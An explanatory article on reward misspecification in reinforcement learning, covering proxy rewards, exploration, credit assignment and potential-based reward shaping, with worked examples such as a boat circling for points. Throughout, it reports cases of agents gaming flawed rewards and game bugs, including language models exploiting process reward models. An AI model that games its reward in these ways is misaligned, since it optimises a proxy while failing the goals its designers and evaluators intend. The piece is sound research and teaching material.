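# Reward misspecification: can better optimisation compensate for a flawed objective?

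## What is the gap between the reward an agent is given and the goal its designer has?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to favour behaviour that earned more reward. Researchers have used the method on video games, helicopters and simulated road traffic, and AI companies use it to train language models. The designer has to choose the reward, which usually only approximates what they want. Reward misspecification is an error in this approximation that changes which behaviour scores best, so the agent can become very good at a task the designer didn't intend.

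The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. A policy is a way of behaving: for every state, a probability for each action. Running a policy produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, whose discounted return is

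G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. The value of a policy is its average return, and the learning algorithm searches for a policy of high value.

Much of the theory uses a second form of the same value. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the matching reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) points out that finding the best policy therefore means maximising a weighted sum over the possible occupancy measures, which is a linear programming problem.

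People who write rewards tend to forget that the agent maximises their sum over time. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid world, where an agent should stay fed but can eat only when it is not thirsty. Of these participants, 53% wrote rewards that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts of the grid. Most participants had rated how good each situation was on its own. One gave a reasonable-sounding 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, but the best policy under that reward was to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

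### True reward and proxy reward

A Markov decision process takes its reward as given. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) observes that the process contains no information about where that reward came from. The paper distinguishes the true reward function, which scores behaviour as the designer intends, from the proxy reward function, which the agent trains on. Often nobody has written down the true reward.

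Designers may use a proxy because the true goal is hard to measure. For example, engineers of recommender systems want users to be better off but settle for clicks or watch time (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022). They may also use one because the true measure is too sparse to learn from, such as a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else. For language models, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), proxies come from human annotations, labels produced by other AI systems, or programs that check the output.

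Many differences between proxy and true reward are harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Leaving something out of the reward can also be harmless. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) imagine a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. A reward that covers only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one. If the reward covers only the attic, however, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. They formally define two rewards as "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This definition is cautious because it applies even if no learning algorithm would ever move between those two policies. Reward hacking itself is behaviour that earns high proxy reward while failing the intended goal.

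### The boat that did not race

The best-known case is the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Players aim to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The OpenAI team assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally.

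DeepMind (2020) later described the CoastRunners example as a problem with a shaping reward, which is extra reward that a designer adds to speed up learning. In OpenAI's account, the reward was the game's score, with nothing added. The difference affects the remedy, because a designer can remove a shaping reward and keep the original reward, but in CoastRunners there was no sounder reward to go back to.

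In a simplified example with invented numbers, a boat can idle, circle for targets or race. The true reward is race progress, and the proxy is race progress plus target points.

| Behaviour | Target points | Race progress | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Switching from idling to racing raises both the proxy and the true reward by 2. Switching from racing to circling raises the proxy by another 2 but lowers the true reward by 2. A designer who has only seen boats idle or race has no reason to suspect the proxy, because it equals the true reward for both behaviours.

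*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of a proxy on this observation. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earned. If the base policy idles half the time and races the other half, the correlation is perfect and the average true reward is 1. Fully optimising the proxy makes the boat circle, which earns a true reward of 0. If the base policy had chosen all three behaviours equally often, the correlation would have been zero, and the designer might have noticed the problem.

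### Three failures that can look alike

A boat that does not race may have gone wrong in quite different ways.

The agent may never have found racing. Agents explore by trying unfamiliar actions and states to find out what they yield, and if the boat stays at the dock throughout training, the algorithm has no example of a race to learn from. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) notes that agents also settle too early on a strategy that is poor but better than all the similar ones. Language-model agents have the same trouble. *My FAULT* (2026) describes a household task, cleaning some lettuce and putting it on a side table, in which all eight attempts used up their 30 steps without success. The training method compares each attempt's outcome with the others in its group, so eight equal failures gave no signal about what to do differently, though a separate reward term for invalid actions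 can still provide one in such groups.

The boat may also have raced without the algorithm being able to work out which actions earned the reward, a problem called credit assignment. If the only reward arrives at the finishing line, after several hundred turns of the wheel, the algorithm has one number with which to judge all of them. The same difficulty arises in the lettuce task. In one failed attempt, the agent searched five places, returned at step 8 to a fridge it had already searched, and then kept cycling through old locations. The method in *My FAULT*, which distributes blame over the steps of a failed attempt, put about 82% on step 8, and a blind judge picked the same step. This is useful for identifying the mistake, but it doesn't show the agent where the lettuce is.

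In misspecification, the agent learns successfully but from the wrong reward. It explores, credits the right actions, and arrives at the behaviour the reward scores highest, which is not what the designer wanted. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) gives a small example. It trained a standard deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return of each action, only on the readings of a cheap sensor. Unaided, the network found two separate ways to exploit the gap between those readings and the cleaning actually done. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had earlier reported the same pattern in the environments it designed to test specification. After some tuning, two agents learned to collect the visible reward quite well but still did badly on a separate performance function.

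It can be hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether its reward is flawed or its optimisation is weak. A self-driving agent that stays parked may have a reward under which staying parked is best. It may also have crashed often early in training and become stuck in a cautious policy that better optimisation would correct. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked at eight driving papers with hand-tuned extra rewards and found that only three reported the return their agents earned. Without the return, a reader who sees frequent collisions cannot tell whether to blame weak optimisation or the reward.

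An engineer can find out whether the reward or the algorithm is at fault by scoring the trained policy and a known good policy on both the given reward and the true one. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls the core of this procedure the Optimization Verification test. His example is a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off, and lands worse than a human pilot. If the pilot's flight also scores higher on the given reward, then that reward ranks the two flights correctly and the algorithm has failed to find the better one, so the engineer should work on the algorithm. If the pilot's flight scores the same or lower, the engineer should work on the reward. The true reward is needed only to confirm that the pilot's landing is better, and a person can judge that without a formula by comparing the two landings.

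For the boat, with racing as the known good policy, the comparison comes out like this:

| Trained policy | Proxy reward, against racing | True reward, against racing | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 against 2 | 0 against 2 | Exploration or credit assignment |
| Circle | 4 against 2 | 0 against 2 | The reward |

An idling boat scores 0 whether exploration or credit assignment failed, but the training record can distinguish the two. If no attempt ever raced, exploration failed. If some attempts raced but the policy did not move towards racing, credit assignment probably failed. Ng's lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, add the simulator as another possible cause. A controller that flies well in simulation but badly in the air suggests a fault in the simulator, which can be identified before anyone changes the reward or the algorithm.

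Comparing two policies can show only that the reward ranks those two correctly. By this test, the idling boat's failure is due to the algorithm, and improving the algorithm is a sensible next step. But the reward is exactly as flawed as it was for the circling boat, so a better algorithm will get the boat away from the dock and, sooner or later, into the lagoon.

A designer can look for this gap without waiting for an agent to misbehave, by choosing two outcomes and checking whether the better one earns more reward. Knox and colleagues used published driving rewards to calculate the totals for two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well but crashes halfway, and one in which it never leaves its parking space. The crash had the higher total under seven of the nine rewards for which they could do the calculation.

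### How hard is the agent optimising?

Whether a flaw matters in practice depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training maximises the proxy. A boat that has barely started to learn will not find the lagoon. Researchers measure this pressure in several ways that do not always agree. Pan and colleagues think of it as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, and vary it by changing model size, the number of training steps, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

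Karwowski and colleagues define optimisation pressure in two ways. In one, they add a bonus for random behaviour to the reward, with weight α, and define the pressure as e^(−α). A large α keeps the agent close to random, and a small α makes it mostly follow the proxy. When the agent makes a single choice among behaviours, it picks each with probability proportional to e^(proxy/α). At α = 2 the boat circles about 67% of the time and races 24%, while at α = 0.5 it circles 98% of the time and races 2%.

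For language models the usual measure is the KL divergence between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀. For a single choice it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)),

where the sum runs over the possible actions. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as training shifts probability onto things the starting policy seldom did. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply it to two ways of optimising against a reward model, which is a proxy learned from data, usually human comparisons. One is reinforcement learning. The other is best-of-n sampling: generate n answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. For best-of-n the divergence has a simple formula, log n − (n−1)/n. A thousand samples come to about 5.9 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) and 60,000 samples to about 10.

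KL divergence measures how far training has moved the policy, but not in which direction. Suppose the boat's starting policy chooses each of three behaviours a third of the time. A policy that always circles and a policy that always races are then both log 3, or about 1.1 nats, from the start. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, and they advise against using it to compare different methods. The two methods looked much more alike when compared by the proxy score they reached.

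KL divergence is still useful as a budget within one method. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy within K nats of its start can gain at most σ√(2K) in true reward. The amount of comparison data behind the proxy also limits the gain, and increasing K does not raise that limit. Policies are usually compared by their action probabilities, but Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing occupancy measures, which also reflect the states an agent reaches. For example, one different turn at the mouth of the lagoon is a small change in the boat's actions, but it can change where the boat spends the rest of its time.

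### Two families of answer

One way to try to compensate for a flawed objective is to improve the optimiser, through wider exploration, better credit assignment, longer training or larger models. The idling boat clearly needs some of these improvements. Not every error in a reward needs correcting, however. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones, depending on the starting policy and the learning algorithm as well as on the reward. For instance, scoring mediocre outputs too low can speed up progress on the true reward by steering the policy away from them.

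The other family changes the reward, or how the agent interprets it. In inverse reward design, the agent treats the written reward as evidence about the goal. Designers can also learn a reward from people's judgements, or use iterative reward design, in which they write a reward, train on it, inspect the result and rewrite it. The circling boat seems to need a change of this kind. Circling is worth 4 on the proxy and racing is worth 2, so an agent that explores more will only confirm that circling scores higher. If the points for circling are cut from 4 to 1, the same agent races.

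## What do better exploration and credit assignment repair?

The idling boat's reward already ranks racing above idling, so a better learning algorithm can help it. In some other tasks the reward is also right, but the agent earns it so rarely that it has almost nothing to learn from. In the 2010s the standard example was the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player earns the first points by picking up a key, after going down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jumping over a skull and climbing a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, estimated that random play earns a reward about once in every half a million steps.

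According to OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), a blog post that preceded the paper, an agent must find a sequence of actions that earns reward and then remember it well enough to repeat it in slightly different situations. Exploration methods help the agent find the sequence, and credit assignment helps the agent remember it.

### Why random play fails

Imagine an agent on a chain of n positions. At each position, one move takes it to the next position and the other sends it back to the start. The only reward is at the far end. This reward is correctly specified, since the only sequence of moves that earns it is the one the designer wants.

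Let E(k) be the average number of moves that random play needs to get k right in a row. The agent first needs E(k−1) moves to get k−1 right, and then makes one more, which half the time sends it back to begin again. So

E(k) = E(k−1) + 1 + ½E(k), which gives E(k) = 2E(k−1) + 2.

Starting from E(0) = 0, the values are 2, 6, 14 and so on, or 2^(n+1) − 2 for a chain of n positions. That is about 2.1 million moves for 20 positions and about 2.1 billion for 30. Brute force helps very little, because ten times as much computing handles a chain only about three positions longer.

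Salimans and Chen avoided the problem by recording one successful game and starting the agent near the end of it. On the chain, the agent would start one move from the reward, learn that move, then start two moves away, and so on. If one success is enough to teach each move, 20 positions take about 230 moves on average, with one wrong guess per position and 1 + 2 + … + 20 moves for the successful attempts. This total grows with the square of the chain's length, whereas the total for random play doubles with each added position. When Salimans and Chen ran a standard learning algorithm on a similar chain, the training needed grew exponentially from the usual start and quadratically when the agent started from points in the demonstration.

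On Montezuma's Revenge, the trained agent scored 74,500 points, beating the demonstration's 71,500 mainly by collecting more diamonds. Training took two weeks on 128 GPUs, and the same method worked much less well on two other hard games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

### Bonuses for novelty

Without a demonstration, the agent needs something else to draw it further along. A count-based bonus pays it for reaching states it has seldom seen. The agent trains on

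r + β/√N(s),

where r is the task's own reward, N(s) is the number of times it has visited state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. The first visit pays β, the fourth pays half of that and the hundredth a tenth. On the chain, every new position now pays something, so the agent can learn the first few moves long before it has seen the last one.

In a video game, two screens are rarely identical, so a plain count would treat nearly every screen as new. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) describes how researchers replaced the count with a "pseudo-count", which a statistical model derives from how familiar the screen looks. Two such methods, from 2016 and 2017, scored 6,600 and 3,705.5 on Montezuma's Revenge, where an average human scores 4,753.

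Random network distillation, from 2018, uses a prediction error instead of a count. One neural network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network trains on the screens the agent has visited to predict those numbers. Its error is small on familiar screens and large on unfamiliar ones, and the agent receives this error as its bonus.

Yuan points to two weaknesses in novelty bonuses. The bonuses shrink as the agent gets used to its surroundings, even if it hasn't solved the task, and the agent may stop in front of something that is always novel, such as a television. Novelty is also only loosely related to progress. On Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with these bonuses often jump needlessly because jumping takes them to positions they could not otherwise reach.

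### Returning before exploring

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argued that earlier methods failed for two reasons. The algorithm loses track of promising places it has already found, and the random actions it mixes into its play stop it from getting back to them. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of states and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a state from the archive, favouring those the agent has seldom visited.
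2. Go back to it without exploring on the way. In a simulator, the program can simply restore the saved state.
3. Explore from there. The Atari version took up to 100 random actions.
4. Add any new states to the archive, with the route that led to them. If the agent has found a higher-scoring or shorter route to a known state, keep that one instead.

To keep the archive manageable, the team shrank each screen to a coarse grey image and treated screens whose shrunken images matched as a single state. On the 20-position chain, an agent that always returned to its furthest position would need about 40 moves if it could restore that position, and about 230 if it had to walk there each time.

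The routes in Go-Explore's archive are fixed lists of actions, which fail as soon as the game varies slightly. So in a second phase the team trained a policy with Salimans and Chen's method, using these routes as the demonstrations.

| Method on Montezuma's Revenge | Help beyond the game's score | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based bonuses | None | 3,705.5 and 6,600 |
| Salimans and Chen | A human demonstration, restored states | 74,500 |
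| Go-Explore | Restored states | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore | Restored states, knowledge of rooms, levels and keys | 1,731,645 |
| Go-Explore with a learned return | Knowledge of rooms, levels and keys | 97,728 |

These scores come from tests of different difficulty. Go-Explore's agents played with "sticky actions", meaning the game sometimes repeats the previous action whatever the agent chooses. With sticky actions, Salimans and Chen's agent averaged only 10,000. The previous best score under sticky actions was 11,618, and the human world record is 1.2 million.

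Irpan (2018), responding to the first announcement of Go-Explore, objected that it needed an environment that was fully predictable or that the programmer could set to any state. Its second phase had the same requirement, and neither condition holds for a physical robot. The version in the last row of the table partly addresses this objection, because its agent learns a policy for travelling back to saved states instead of restoring them. It scored far lower than the version that restores states, though its score was still rising when training stopped.

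Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on a specified one of four shelves, two of which were behind latched doors. It earned a reward only when the object reached the right shelf. PPO, a standard algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames of training. With a count-based bonus of 1/√N, it found none in two billion, and it never learned to grasp the object reliably, although the bonus rewarded touching it. Go-Explore's exploration phase found successful routes to all four shelves within 20 million frames, and 198 of the 200 full training runs produced a reliable policy.

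When a simple reward for success is too sparse to learn from, designers often write a more detailed one, such as a reward for getting closer to the goal. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that such rewards are a common cause of reward hacking. An algorithm that explores well enough to learn from the simple reward lets the designer leave out the detailed one. I think this is the strongest argument for exploration as a remedy for flawed objectives, but it only shows that exploration can help designers avoid a bad proxy, not that it can correct one already in use.

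Simple rewards can also omit requirements. In some of the solutions that Go-Explore found, the robot threw the object onto the shelf, while in others it set the object down gently. Both earned the same reward, even though throwing could break a fragile object. The team also had to add a penalty for taking the object off the shelf again.

### Which moves earned the reward?

Suppose the agent has finally reached the end of the chain and earned its one reward.

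Temporal-difference learning keeps an estimate V(s) of the future return from each state. After every move, the algorithm computes the error

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

and shifts V(current state) by a fraction of δ. If all the estimates start at zero, the first success raises only the estimate for the last position before the reward. On the next attempt, the position before that one can rise, and so on. On a chain of 20, the starting position needs at least 20 attempts to get any credit.

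Eligibility traces speed this up. The algorithm keeps a record of recently visited states, multiplies each entry by γλ at every step, and applies each error to all the recorded states in proportion to their entries. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, the first success already shifts the estimate for the starting position by 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%, of the shift for the last position. With λ = 0, the method again passes credit back one step at a time. With λ = 1, every move gets full credit or blame for the final outcome, including moves that had nothing to do with it, which makes learning noisy.

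Hindsight experience replay, from 2017, relabels a failed attempt with the goal it reached, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. If a robot is meant to put a block on the left shelf but drops it on the right one, the algorithm stores the attempt a second time as a success at reaching the right shelf. The designer has to supply a rule that can check any goal, and the task needs many similar goals. Relabelling changes which goal the stored attempt counts towards, but the rule for judging success stays the same.

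RUDDER (2018) moves reward to earlier steps in an attempt. It trains a network to predict the final return from the part of the attempt seen so far, then rewards each step by the change in that prediction. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for opening a door, and the prediction rises from 0 to 0.7 when the agent picks up the key and to 1 when it opens the door. RUDDER gives 0.7 for picking up the key and 0.3 for opening the door, which still add up to 1. If there is no discounting and the final prediction is accurate, every attempt keeps its original total reward, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

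### Exploration and credit in language models

All of these methods date from 2020 or earlier, and eligibility traces are decades old. But researchers are now adapting many of them for language models, where the reward is often a single score for a long answer. Yang and colleagues found that usual practice in 2026 is still fairly crude. The model explores mainly by sampling words at random, and the most common training methods give every word in an answer the same credit.

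The best known of these methods, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question. Each answer's credit is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, every word in those two gets a credit of about +1.73, including the words in any mistakes the model later corrected. Every word in the other six gets about −0.58. If all eight fail, as in the lettuce task, every credit is zero.

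Several newer methods assign credit to individual steps:

- VinePPO goes back to a point partway through an answer and has the model finish it several times. If six of eight continuations succeed from just before a step and only two of eight from just after it, that step's credit is −0.5.
- TEMPO gets similar information without extra sampling. It arranges the answers in a group as a tree of shared openings and adjusts the credit at the points where they part.
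- GiGPO is for agents that take many actions. It compares different actions that the agent took from the same situation in different attempts.
- GRPO-λ brings eligibility traces to GRPO.

Yang and colleagues report consistent improvements from VinePPO, TEMPO and GRPO-λ, but say that systematic comparisons are scarce, so it is hard to know how much each idea contributes. Traces have a particular problem with long answers. At the common setting of λ = 0.95, only about 0.6% of a final reward reaches a word 100 places earlier, unless the value estimates have already carried it back. The recent method VC-PPO addresses this by using different values of λ for the policy and the value estimates.

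Researchers have also adapted the exploration methods to language models. FR3E, inspired by Go-Explore, returns to the points in an answer where the model was most uncertain and samples new continuations from there. R³ starts the model near the end of a worked solution and moves the start backwards, as Salimans and Chen did with their recorded game. Irpan's objection is much weaker here, because a program can restore any point in a text exactly by feeding the model the text up to that point. The objection applies again once a model acts on the outside world, for instance by sending an email.

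Novelty bonuses have carried over less well, because it isn't obvious what should count as novel in a text. Some methods reward improbable words, and Yang and colleagues warn that a model can earn that bonus by writing incoherently.

In one case, the credit rule itself encouraged reward hacking. A process reward model is a learned proxy that scores each step of a piece of reasoning. Training usually adds up those scores, so a model can make up for a bad step by writing more steps that score well. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest future score, which substantially reduced the problem. For example, a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 beats one with scores of 0.8 and 0.8 under the sum, by 1.9 to 1.6, but loses under the minimum, by 0.1 to 0.8. Researchers classify this as credit assignment, but I would count it as a change to the objective because it changes which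 solution scores best.

### When the reward is wrong

With that exception, the methods above take the task's reward as given and bring the agent closer to the behaviour that scores highest under it. (A novelty bonus can interfere with this while it lasts, but the fixed potential-based bonuses that Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* leave the best policy unchanged.) If the reward is wrong, the same methods help the agent find and learn any exploits it allows.

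One frequently told example is weaker than it sounds. During its record game of Montezuma's Revenge, Salimans and Chen's agent waited long enough for a key to reappear, then took a different route from the demonstration. The notes accompanying the code, *atari reset*, describe this as exploiting a flaw in the emulator, the program that imitates the old console. But Salimans and Chen's later paper describes it as a feature of the game that they had not known about, and if they are right, the agent was just playing the game well.

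In an early Go-Explore experiment on the same game, 57 of 100 runs finished the first level. In 51 of those 57, the highest-scoring route used a bug that let the agent stay in a treasure room where gems worth 1,000 points kept appearing. Better exploration had found the bug, but the researchers had to decide that those points shouldn't count and filter out the routes before training the final policy.

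Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, saw something similar in Q*bert, a platform-hopping game. They used an evolution strategy, which makes hundreds of slightly altered copies of a network, plays a game with each, and moves towards the copies with the best total scores. After the equivalent of one hour of training, none of their three runs averaged more than 8,000 points. After five hours, one averaged 263,242. Its agent finished the first level, then hopped about, apparently at random, until the platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million. *Back to Basics* describes this as an in-game bug of unknown cause. The agent did not trigger it reliably, and 22 of the 30 evaluation games ended with a low score.

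Another of their Q*bert agents repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off the edge of the platforms instead of trying to complete the level. It lost a life each time but earned enough points to win the life back. This strategy did not rely on a bug, and the failure is much the same as in CoastRunners.

More search would still have been useful elsewhere in the same experiments. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this a local optimum, meaning a poor policy that is hard to leave. The evolution strategy searched too narrowly in Seaquest but widely enough to find a bug in Q*bert, and the designers could not have predicted from its settings which would happen.

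The boat can show how better exploration produces both results. Suppose that finding the race takes 5 correct moves in a row, finding the circle of targets takes 15, and a wrong move sends the boat back to the start, as in the chain. Random play needs 62 moves on average to find racing and 65,534 to find circling. In 10,000 moves of training, it has about a one in seven chance of finding the circle. Most likely the boat learns to race, as its designer wanted, and the flaw in the reward goes unnoticed. The designer gets this outcome by luck, not by deliberately limiting the optimiser, for example with a short planning horizon.

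If the boat returns to its furthest position before exploring, as in Go-Explore, it will almost certainly find both racing and circling. Even if it has to travel back each time, it needs about 20 moves to find racing and 135 to find circling. Better credit assignment then makes circling easier to learn. At the mouth of the lagoon, turning into it raises the predicted score from 2 for racing to 4 for circling, so RUDDER would give the boat 2 points for that turn.

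## When does a reward added to help learning change the goal?

RUDDER moves reward to earlier steps without changing an attempt's total. Reward shaping is simpler. Designers add reward for behaviour they expect to lead to success. The agent trains on R + F, where R is the task's own reward and F is the addition. The designer intends F only as help and still judges the result by R alone, but the learning algorithm maximises the sum without distinguishing between the two terms.

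In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) mentions a similar case, in which a football robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

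Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving publications they surveyed used shaping, for instance by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. That penalty also discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Designers can easily miss such a mistake, because the agent may learn faster even though the best performance it can reach is lower.

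Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the bicycle's problem to a short road with four positions and a goal at the end. Each move along the road gives a reward of −1, the final move onto the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting, so riding directly to the goal gives a total of 97. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move forward along the road. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes back one position and forward again, and it can always increase its total reward by delaying the goal.

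Klassen fixes this by numbering the positions 0, 3, 6 and 9, giving the goal a 9 as well, and adding the change in this number to the agent's reward. Moving forward still adds 3 to the reward, but moving back now subtracts 3.

| Ride | Original reward | With 3 for each move forward | With the change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One move back on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
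| Ten moves back on the way | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The repaired reward is 9 higher than the original for every ride, so it ranks the rides in the same order.

### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this repair works in general. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent

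F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from state s to state s′. Over a trajectory that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra reward adds up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The later potentials cancel in the same way, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T moves. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as T grows. The added reward then totals −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and cannot change which policy is best.

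The argument applies from any state onwards. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and then behaving as well as possible. With shaping, this becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the best action stays the same. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for every policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one.

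Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding a bonus of this form is the only change that is safe in every environment. Other bonuses are not necessarily harmful, as Bahrpeyma points out, but the designer has to know something about the particular environment to be sure that one is safe.

Tasks that end need an extra condition, which Grześ worked out in 2017. If an episode stops after N moves, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. Suppose a boat race without discounting stops after a fixed time, and the lagoon has a potential of 5. A boat that ends in the lagoon gets 5 points more than one that ends somewhere with a potential of zero. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends removes this incentive.

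By the theorem, potential-based shaping leaves the optimal behaviour under the original reward unchanged, whether or not that reward is right. In the earlier example, the boat's proxy gave 4 for circling and 2 for racing. With a potential of 3 at the dock, where the boat starts, these become 1 and −1, so circling still scores 2 more than racing. Potential-based shaping can therefore help a boat that has trouble learning to race, but only if its reward already favours racing.

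### How much does a safe bonus help?

The ideal potential for a state is the best return the agent can get from there. With that potential, the shaped reward averages zero for the best action in every state and is negative on average for every worse action, so the agent could choose correctly by looking one move ahead. A designer who knew these returns would have little need to train an agent, but a rough estimate can still help. Ng and colleagues tested a rough estimate in a grid where each move went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. They also built potentials for tasks with subgoals, such as collecting flags in order, and reported substantial reductions in learning time.

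In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora showed that potential-based shaping helps in the same way as changing a learner's initial estimates. Some algorithms keep a table of estimated returns for each action in each state. If one learner starts with zeros in its table and receives the shaping reward, and another starts with Φ(s) and receives no shaping, they make the same updates throughout training. With most ordinary ways of choosing actions, they also behave identically. The potential acts as a first guess about which states are good, which the learner gradually corrects through experience.

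Potential-based shaping may help other algorithms less. Policy-gradient methods, for example, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) proved in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that potential-based shaping leaves the average update in these methods unchanged and can make individual updates noisier.

Learning can also depend on details that the theorem treats as irrelevant, such as a constant added to every potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that such a shift can make shaping more effective, depending on the agent's initial estimates and the task's rewards. For example, with γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still in a state with a potential of −10 receives a shaping reward of −9.9 + 10 = 0.1 at every step. Over an endless run, the discounted total is 10, the same as for every other policy starting there. Early in training,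 however, the agent may have learned only that standing still is rewarded. Adding 10 to every potential would reduce the shaping reward for standing still in that state to zero.

### Novelty bonuses and the noisy television

The novelty bonuses used in Montezuma's Revenge generally do not have the safe form. They reward the agent for reaching an unfamiliar state but subtract nothing when it leaves, so the bonuses do not cancel. They also change during training, but this alone would not break the guarantee. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that potentials may change over time, as long as the potential used when the agent leaves a state is the same one used when it arrived.

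A bonus stops affecting the best policy once it has faded, but a bonus for unpredictability does not fade in front of a television showing random images. Forbes and colleagues describe an experiment in which Burda and colleagues put such a television in a simulated maze. Their agent earned a bonus for reaching places where it could not predict what would happen next, and it became "addicted" to the screen. A programmer who trained an agent to play Pokémon ran into a version of the same problem because the game's bushes are visually noisy.

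Suppose the exit of a maze is ten moves away and gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.99. Leaving is worth about 0.91. If the television gives a bonus of 0.05 at every step, watching it forever is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, so the bonus makes staying the best policy.

The designer could cut the bonus to 0.005. Watching would then be worth 0.5, and leaving would again be the better choice. But a smaller bonus gives the agent less reason to explore, and the designer has to know roughly what the exit is worth to choose a safe size.

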